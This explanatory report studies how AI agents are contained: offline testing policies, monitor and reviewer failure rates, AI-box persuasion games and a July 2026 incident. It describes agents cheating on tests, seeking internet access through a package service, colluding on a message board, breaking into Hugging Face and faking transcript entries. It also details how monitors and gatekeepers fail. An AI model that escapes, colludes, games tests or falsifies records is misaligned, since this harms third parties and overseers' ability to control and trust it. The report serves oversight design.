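The ban on indirect routes is probably the more important half. The jobs behind the July incident had no direct internet access either, and OpenAI concluded that this was not enough when jobs could reach shared services and other connected systems. OpenAI now places one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the whole computing cluster. It is also restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk jobs can still reach.

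OpenAI relies on gateways and firewalls rather than a data diode, and adds technical controls to try to stop a job from altering its own network boundary. A diode prevents this by having no transmitter. But OpenAI's controls also raise an alert when something tries to get round them, so they can reveal failed attempts.

Anthropic tightened its policy in two stages. In August it applied the same offline default to its own hacking evaluations that it asked of outside testers. It allowed exceptions where it could "reliably detect and halt" a run that went beyond its scope, so live access depended on good monitoring. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

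In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension covers all evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Because some of the actions occurred in everyday internal use and not in tests, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), restricting evaluations addresses only part of the problem.

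Anthropic suspended live access even though it judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. The guarantee it requires before restoring access is hard to provide. Engineers can guarantee that a link carries no outgoing data, but nobody can yet guarantee what an agent will do with an open connection. If Anthropic applies the condition literally, the suspension could last a long time. More likely, it will accept a monitor with a low enough failure rate, which would return it to the position it took in August.

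Anthropic reports that internet access is also no longer standard in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

### What testing loses

The most obvious loss is realism. A criminal who misuses a model will have the internet, with its manuals, software and lists of known flaws. A model tested without them may score lower, so its developer may underestimate what a criminal could do with it. A good offline library reduces this error, but only for material that somebody thought to include.

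Cutting off the internet can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task in a training run without internet access. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on several online documents. It looked for a solution for a long time and eventually tried, but failed, to get online through the service that supplied its software packages. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service, asking other agents to upload it.

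Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that every exercise is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for other ways to do so and may go out of bounds. Testers who move an old set of exercises offline therefore have to check each one for links and files that the agent can no longer reach.

In return for this work, every run uses the same pages, so a change in a model's score cannot come from a change in the web. Testers can also leave published solutions out of the copy, which removes a common way to cheat.

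Evidence about how an agent treats real websites is the hardest thing to replace. Anthropic learned through live access that Claude would submit a sensitive form when it should not have. Testers can put a dummy form in an offline copy of a website and record whether the agent submits it, at no risk to anyone. But old dates and broken links may show the agent that the site is a copy, and it may take less care there than on a real one. Practising on thousands of copied websites could also teach a model to assume that the next one is a copy.

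## Experiments on people who watch for rare events

When an agent needs an open connection, a diode can't prevent misuse, so the agent's operators depend on somebody noticing it. The simplest plan is to have a person watch the whole time. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with radar displays, X-ray images and simulated cockpits. Participants often missed events that they knew about, were looking for and could easily recognise.

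### How attention fades during a watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that he examined the operators' working conditions and then recreated them in a laboratory. In his "Clock Test", published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank white surface, one step every second. Now and then it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report it.

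Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that there were 12 such jumps in 20 minutes. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Performance fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low. Over two hours, the share of jumps missed rose from about one in six to more than one in four. Those who took the break recovered completely.

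Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. One group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when they received a call encouraging them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals at that point, but the warning had no effect.

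*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that a break, a phone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone result fits this conclusion if the interruption helped and the encouragement didn't. If so, reminding reviewers how much damage a missed escape could do will probably not keep them alert.

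Researchers still disagree about what gets worse during a watch. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to the problem in the early 1960s, separates a watcher's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well they can tell a signal from harmless activity. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they report one. In the standard version of the theory,

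d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a watcher reports 84% of signals and 2.3% of harmless events, which gives d′ = 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later they have become more reluctant to speak up, and report 50% of signals and 0.13% of harmless events. Now d′ = 0 − (−3), which is still 3. The watcher can tell the two apart as well as before but misses three times as many signals.

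Some early experiments found only this growing caution, and others found a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that watchers stop paying attention for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep. Recent studies reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues point to caution and lapses in attention more consistently than to lost sensitivity. An organisation can counter caution by making it easy to report a doubtful case, but a watcher whose attention has lapsed needs a break.

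The decline does not appear in every job. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that specialists reading mammograms mostly improved as a session went on. The paper suggests that this is because mammograms are more varied than a radar display, the specialists care about finding disease, and a tumour stays on the image for as long as they want to look, whereas a submarine's echo disappears. It also cites a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace, which found only limited evidence of a decline.

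Someone watching an agent's commands scroll past is in much the same position as the radar operator. Reading a transcript afterwards is closer to reading a mammogram, because the evidence remains available. Making the agent wait for a person to approve its next action gives a live reviewer some of the same advantage, but creates a different problem, discussed below.

### When there is almost never anything to find

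Besides getting tired, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports this roughly fourfold increase.

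One explanation for why people miss rare events is that they learn to give up sooner when they almost never find anything. They may also fall into a rhythm of pressing the "nothing there" button. In some experiments, people caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. This could help reviewers who can reopen a case, but not a live monitor whose decision lets a command through.

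The effect can make people miss one kind of target while they remain good at finding others. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. The game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff thinks searchers adjust to how often each item appears and give less priority to the rare ones. By the same logic, a reviewer who sees agents cheat on tests every day might become very good at spotting cheating but remain poor at spotting an attempt to reach another company's computers.

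Experienced people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These rates don't measure the effect of rarity alone, because real tumours and hidden weapons can also be hard to see.

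Nearly all of this research used pictures, while an overseer of AI agents mostly reads text. The effect probably carries over to some extent, because it seems to come from people's expectations rather than their eyesight, but its size could be quite different. Real escape attempts may also be far rarer than the targets in these experiments. If one session in a million contained an attempt, an experimenter matching that rate would need a million trials to show a participant a single target.

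### People who supervise reliable machines

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge made the general argument against relying on a human watcher. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work and take over when it goes wrong. That person gets little practice, has little to do for long periods, and faces only the cases that the designers could not handle.

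*Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary, reproduces a passage in which Bainbridge draws on Mackworth's work. She writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She therefore considers it humanly impossible to monitor for unlikely abnormalities and would use an automatic alarm instead, though somebody would then have to notice when the alarm stops working.

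Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the jumps after two hours, so "impossible" is too strong. Her argument about the division of labour holds up better, and a cockpit experiment ten years later supports it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people without pilot training do three tasks at once in a simulator. Participants kept an aircraft on target by hand, managed its fuel by hand, and watched for faults that the automated system monitoring the engine gauges sometimes failed to deal with.

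For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant throughout, and for others it alternated between high and low. The constant group detected about 33% of the failures and the alternating group about 82%. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced "complacency", meaning people check an automated system less than they should. In a second experiment, the participants only had to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

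That second result suggests that a reviewer with no other duties can do much better than an engineer who glances at a monitor between other tasks. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and the automation failed far more often than a good AI monitor would. A dedicated reviewer on an eight-hour shift still has to deal with fatigue and with how rarely failures occur.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) compares research on complacency and automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of weighing other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they do something wrong because the machine recommended it. The review found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects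 experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. The EU's AI Act expects human overseers of high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

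The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and failed to predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second, because Uber's engineers had built in a delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. A warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

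The driver had been looking down at a phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

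The crash shows how safeguards can come to depend on each other without anyone intending it. The engineers could accept a one-second delay because a driver was there to react, while the driver had a car that handled the road without help nearly all the time. An AI company could make the same mistake by tuning its monitor to raise fewer alarms because it assumes a person is also watching. However, one crash can't show how often safety drivers fail, and watching television is a more extreme lapse than letting your mind wander.

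### Approving an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The agent waits for an answer, so the person doesn't have to catch a fleeting event. But an agent that works for an hour may ask dozens of times, and nearly every request is harmless. Approval fatigue is the habit, developed after many such requests, of agreeing without reading properly.

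*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Testing for fatigue would require inserting requests that users should refuse and counting how many they approve.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) came closer to such a test in *Plan-Then-Execute*, an experiment with 248 people who used AI agents for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could take part in planning and in execution. Taking part in execution could help when the plan was good, but people readily trusted plausible-looking plans that were wrong.

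Persuasive explanations are a harder problem than boredom because they may mislead even a rested, alert reviewer. A person asked to approve the next command in Anthropic's incidents would have read the models' reasons for thinking that their targets were not real. The experiment did not test this directly, because its agents made ordinary planning errors in tasks whose aims the participants understood. Somebody approving commands in an unfamiliar hacking exercise has less knowledge to help them catch a mistake.

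### One real alarm in a thousand

If people cannot watch everything, software can watch first and pass on only what looks suspicious. The difficulty then comes from the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that contain a real attempt. Suppose that a company runs ten million sessions and ten of them contain an escape attempt. Its monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it produces

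- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms
- 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the monitor catches nearly every attempt and wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand. Harmless sessions outnumber real attempts by a million to one, so even this low error rate produces about a thousand false alarms for every real attempt. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs almost 1,700 hours of work to find ten attempts.

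The people who review these alarms are also searching for rare targets. If they miss 30% of the real alarms, as Wolfe's participants did at 1% prevalence, they recognise about seven of the ten attempts. The overall detection rate is then 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69%. If they do only as well as the game players did with the rarest items, it drops to about 27%. These human error rates come from picture searches, so they are only illustrations. Still, a company that advertised its monitor's 99% detection rate would be leaving out the reviewers, who are the less reliable part of the system.

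Improving the detection rate would hardly help here, because a monitor that caught every attempt would catch only 0.1 more attempts on average. If the company instead cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, reviewers would have about 1,000 false alarms to check, and about one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

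A company might even catch more attempts with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose that a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.01% flags only 90% of attempts, but the shorter queue lets reviewers recognise 90% of the real alarms instead of 70%. Together, the monitor and reviewers would then catch 81% of attempts, up from the original 69%. The company would have to measure whether reviewers actually improve that much.

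The calculation assumes that each false alarm is investigated separately. In practice, many would have the same cause, such as a routine software update that looks like a forbidden connection. A reviewer who understands one can dismiss thousands together. This saves a lot of time, but the reviewer would also dismiss a real attempt that resembles the update. Network security analysts already do similar work. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their job as tedious, requiring long periods of attention to large numbers of alerts that are mostly false positives.

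Watching looks better if the aim is to learn that a problem exists. With a combined detection rate of 27%, the company would still have about a 96% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. It could then halt its other runs and investigate. But it might miss seven attempts before catching the eighth.

### Shifts, planted cases and smaller workloads

Shorter shifts have the best evidence, at least against fatigue. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. However, changing the watcher is harder when the job needs context. Watching the pointer on Mackworth's clock needed none, but someone who takes over in the twentieth hour of an agent's work has to find out what it has been doing. Bainbridge noted that industrial operators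 would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Shorter shifts also do little to reduce the rare-target effect, because a rested reviewer still expects to find nothing.

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce that effect, and most have failed. Becker and colleagues list several:

- using an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at
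- filming people while they searched, which improved detection in general but left the penalty for rare targets in place
- showing half of the items at a time
- making people wait before they could answer

Planted test cases have done better. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each completed a control block of 250 searches, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra trials. For about half of the students, the extra trials each contained a known target and were scattered through the block. For the others, the extra trials came in a single burst in the middle, and half contained a target. After each extra trial, the students learned whether there had been a target. Both methods increased the share of real targets the students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

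Many countries require airports to use a system that projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners when they spot one. The system is mainly meant to train screeners and measure their performance, and US screeners who fall below the standard must take remedial training. A company could similarly plant simulated escape attempts among the alerts its reviewers check. Even if this did not make reviewers more attentive, the company would learn how many of the simulated attempts they missed.

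The further experiments showed why planting cases might help less than expected. When people searched for both T and O, how much the planted cases helped them find each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to shapes resembling the frequently planted targets, but that they did not inspect more items. Planted escape attempts modelled on last year's incidents might therefore prepare reviewers for similar attempts but do little to help them detect a new kind.

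Planted cases were also frequent, making up one trial in six. At that ratio, the company in the example would have to add about 2,000 fake attempts to its 10,000 alerts. Other studies are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the bursts of frequent targets in an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond having two people screen each image. The evidence for this double reading is also mixed, and it doubles the work.

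Reducing overseers' workload addresses the conditions that produce complacency. In the cockpit experiments, people who only had to monitor did well, so overseers should probably not have to combine monitoring with other demanding work. Operators can also reduce the number of decisions overseers make. Anthropic (2025) reports in *Beyond permission prompts* that running its coding agent inside a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could act freely within fixed limits. A larger share of the remaining requests then concerns attempts to cross a boundary. This approach depends on the sandbox containing the agent, because nobody approves the actions inside it.

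Automated screening can shorten the queue further. Suppose a second monitor checks the 10,010 alarms in the example and correctly flags 95% of the real ones. How useful it is depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first monitor.

| Arrangement | Alarms that reach a person | Real attempts among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | about 10,010 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
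| Second monitor wrongly passes on 1% of the false alarms | about 110 | 9.4 | 1 in 12 |
| Second monitor wrongly passes on half of the false alarms | about 5,010 | 9.4 | 1 in 530 |

A second monitor that judges sessions independently of the first cuts a year's work to a few days and misses only half an escape attempt on average, but it helps very little if it flags the same harmless sessions as the first. AI companies now use automated monitors in roughly this role.

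Bainbridge's question about the alarm then becomes pressing, because people no longer see any session that the software classifies as harmless. Random checks are unlikely to find missed attempts when attempts are so rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of the ten million sessions at random, they have a one in a thousand chance of picking any particular missed attempt. Operators can learn more by planting simulated attempts among the sessions the monitor checks and counting how many produce an alarm.

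## Role-plays and persuasion experiments: could a confined system talk its way out

The watchers in the last section failed because they missed something. A person who reads a system's messages can also notice everything and still make the wrong decision because the messages persuaded them. This danger is greatest with a gatekeeper, a person who talks with a confined system and has the power to release it. The gatekeeper is part of the confinement and is difficult to test.

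Two kinds of evidence are relevant to how easily such a person gives in. In the early 2000s, enthusiasts acted out the situation over text chat, with a human playing the AI. In 2026, two research groups measured how much real AI models can change people's opinions, and one also measured donations. None of this work tested a working guard with a real confined system.

### The AI-box game

Around 2002, people often told Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would do no harm if its makers kept it confined until it had convinced them it was friendly. He replied that the AI would talk its makers into releasing it. When people said they could not imagine anything it could say to change their minds, he proposed a game to show they were wrong. He would play the AI in a private chat, and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them $10.

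After the second game, Yudkowsky published a full set of rules:

- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none, but must keep talking for an agreed minimum time, usually two hours.
- The person playing the AI may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. Tricking the gatekeeper does not count, even if a real AI could have used the trick to get out.
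- The gatekeeper decides alone, has the authority to release the AI, and may not consult friends during the game.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games on those terms, won the first, lost the next two and stopped, with three wins in five games.

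Justin Corwin ran a longer series of 26 trials, also in the role of the AI. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* entry, both men persuaded their gatekeepers "on many - but not all - occasions", but the entry gives no exact count of Corwin's successes. Yudkowsky's opponents approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, whereas Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit.

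These differences make it unwise to pool the 31 games. Someone who seeks out the challenge is probably determined to win it. Corwin's subjects had not boasted that they could resist, so they may have been easier to persuade, but they were also more like ordinary employees who happen to have the job. An open-ended trial gives the gatekeeper more time to change their mind than most real conversations do.

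### What the games can prove

The games were prompted by people who claimed that nothing anyone typed could make them open the box. A few of those people then opened it, which refutes the claim. Since a human persuaded them, a much more capable AI presumably could too.

The role-play games are a poor guide to how often a confined AI would talk its way out, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Gatekeepers released the AI in three of five games, or 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to about 95%. Even that range applies only if the five players resemble the gatekeepers an AI company would employ, and they were volunteers with a strong interest in arguments about AI.

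The stakes may have mattered too. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in the last three games, where giving in would have cost the gatekeeper thousands of dollars. This is weak evidence that higher stakes help people resist, because two losses falling at random among the five games would both land in the last three 30% of the time. The type of opponent had also changed. Yudkowsky at first played only against people who seriously proposed to box an AI, and he thought the later ones were mostly curious.

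The secrecy rule weakens the evidence most. In July 2002, Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list that he didn't want readers to look at the transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced. That is a fair worry, since people are bad at predicting how they would behave under pressure. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have had a reason that would not exist with a real AI. Yudkowsky partly makes up for this by asking players to announce each game beforehand, which makes failures harder to hide, and by asking gatekeepers who give in to confirm it publicly.

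*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a sceptical essay, compares the games with prisons. Guards seldom release prisoners on request, even prisoners cleverer than they are, and the essay expresses doubt that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real cell in a few hours. The comparison is useful because it shows that the game's rules don't forbid release. The gatekeeper has the authority to open the box, while a prison guard who let someone out would be committing a crime. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the gatekeeper can physically release the AI but has no right to, though he left it for others to try.

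In other respects, the game makes escape harder than it would be for a real system. It could get out by deceiving the gatekeeper, which the game's rules exclude, and it would not have to stop after two hours. It could also try again with the next person on shift.

A gatekeeper can also refuse to engage. The person who played the AI in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* lost, and reported that the gatekeeper had found the game uninteresting. One reader commented that a gatekeeper who had decided to refuse whatever the AI said would be bored for two hours. Refusing to engage has little downside in a game, but it has more in a laboratory, where the gatekeeper is there because somebody wants to learn something from the system.

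### How persuasive AI models are now

A human played the AI in the role-plays because no AI in 2002 could hold the conversation. Current models can, and in text they persuade better than people who persuade professionally or in competitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

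In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
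|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

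In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked with an AI, some talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group talked about something else. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3p, more than three times as much.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading is some reassurance about elections but very little about gatekeepers, who would need to stay persuaded only long enough to release the system.

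All of these participants had agreed to have the conversation. A confined system might instead try to influence its overseers gradually, in the course of ordinary work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something similar on 3,160 registered voters from three US states, of whom 2,566 completed the final survey. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot that the researchers had built. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

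- One group used the ordinary chatbot.
- Another used a version with instructions to argue covertly against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

On a yes-or-no version of the question, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, a result too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' full attitude scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

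The covert chatbot had a small effect partly because 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. But if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it still averaged only about 0.057 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark, made at most once in a session, seems to be a weak form of persuasion.

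This is mildly reassuring about engineers who use an AI system every day for unrelated work. A gatekeeper is more like the people who had the open conversation, because the gatekeeper is there to decide whether to release the system. But an open appeal is far easier to detect than a covert one, because it is in the transcript, where a colleague who took no part in the conversation can read it.

### An opinion is not a release

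A person who gives 20p to charity spends their own money and breaks no rule. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes and leave open whether AI would be as persuasive when the stakes are higher. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas a trained guard has a firm view, or at least firm instructions, and knows that colleagues will find out what happened.

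The experiments also measured averages, whereas a release is a single yes-or-no decision. If a guard's willingness to open the box were 5 on a scale of 100, and the guard would act only above 90, a shift of 13 points, roughly what the AI models achieved, would not get the box opened. But operators have to worry about the most persuadable guard at the moment when that guard is easiest to persuade, which an average doesn't measure. If one conversation in 1,000 ended in a release, an organisation that held 1,000 conversations would have about a 63% chance of at least one release. None of the experiments measured such a rate, because none gave participants anything to release.

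In some ways, the real situation is worse than the experiments suggest. The gatekeeper's decision may not look like a release. Staff at an AI company are more likely to be asked to unblock a website or extend a permission, which they are authorized to do, and the last section described how readily people approve such requests. In a UK test described in a later section, an agent pressured a real developer who had never agreed to be a gatekeeper.

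People are also poor at noticing when they are being misled. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. A gatekeeper who relies on sensing deception would therefore get little warning. A sincere mistake by the system, like those in Anthropic's incidents, can be just as convincing as a lie.

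Training may help a little. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But that lead doesn't measure resistance to persuasion, and knowing about a policy is different from knowing how a system might try to influence you. Trained guards probably differ greatly from survey participants, but nobody can yet quantify the difference.

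### Taking the decision out of the conversation

People who discussed the game soon began to suggest safeguards, such as making sure that no single person could open the box. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a gaming forum, Byzantine Laser pointed out that a prisoner who wins over one guard still has to get past another at the front door, who has much less interest in the prisoner. By analogy, people who have little or no contact with a system should control its links to the outside world. Another contributor observed that psychologists talk with prisoners all the time but never have the keys.

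Having one person talk to the system and another decide whether to release it is probably better than adding more gatekeepers who do both. Extra gatekeepers help much less if they all read the same conversation, because the same argument could persuade them all. One persuaded gatekeeper can also persuade the others. Someone who never sees the conversation can only be persuaded second-hand, by a colleague who has to justify the release in their own words.

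There is no direct evidence of how much splitting the job helps. Yudkowsky listed several committee versions of the game that he had no time to run. Sandberg, later a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, suggested in 2002 that a committee and an audience could sit together in one room while the AI player took part through a computer link. Byzantine Laser expected success rates to drop sharply once three people were involved, which sounds plausible but is a guess. Splitting the job also would not stop a system that achieves its aims through the programs it writes, without being released.

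Another proposal is to limit the conversation. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) cite the role-plays as a reason not to let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence. At a still higher level, they would treat even its log files with great care. They think restricting the AI to very short replies, as in Yampolskiy's protocol, would be effective but would severely limit its usefulness.

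There is at least an indirect test of this proposal. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, roughly 50 words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 words at once. Its effect on opinions fell from about 14 points to about 10, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The cap therefore brought the AI down to the level of a very good human persuader, but Yudkowsky also typed at human speed, and some gatekeepers still opened the box for him. An operator who wants more protection has to restrict what the system may write about as well as how much it writes.

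Such a limit hardly hinders most of today's agents, which have no need to discuss their own confinement with anyone. It is a bigger problem when the overseer needs an explanation to judge a request, because letting the system explain itself helps if it is honest but also gives it a chance to mislead the overseer if it isn't.

The remaining proposal is to fix the rules in advance. Yudkowsky's opponents could resolve beforehand to refuse, and some still gave in, so private determination isn't enough. Hal Finney, a reader of the rules, recommended that the gatekeeper first answer questions in public about why the AI should stay in the box. He wanted outsiders to find a later change of mind more convincing, but a public commitment might also make the gatekeeper harder to persuade. A written rule goes further by tying the decision to conditions outside the conversation, such as a completed test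 or a second signature, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to win the argument or even understand it.

A written rule can also impose a delay. Another reader of the game that the AI player found frustrating wrote that, with a real AI, they would think a plausible argument over for a night and ask other people about it. The game forbids asking others, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to reflect, the players skip ahead a week. Time alone may not do much, so most of the benefit of waiting would have to come from consulting other people. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and about 60% of the effect on their views remained three weeks later.

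A weakness of rules fixed in advance is that somebody has to decide when an exception applies, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on internet access. A system that could not argue for its release could still argue that its case met the conditions, and the person judging that argument would again be a gatekeeper, though with a narrower question to answer.

Companies could measure how well such arrangements work by having an AI model play the confined system and make requests to the staff who actually approve exceptions, then counting how many requests succeed under each set of rules. They would not have to publish the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models, but the researchers released 24 examples and the data outsiders need to check the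 results.

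## A case report: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-documented escape so far happened in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No gatekeeper was involved. OpenAI's staff had noticed related trouble three times in the preceding weeks but had not permanently stopped the tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and stopped it almost six days before OpenAI's next alert.

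In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a research model that it never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

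Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had faked, so a transcript does not by itself prove what an agent did. However, OpenAI reports that no tampering it saw reached the logs its monitors read.

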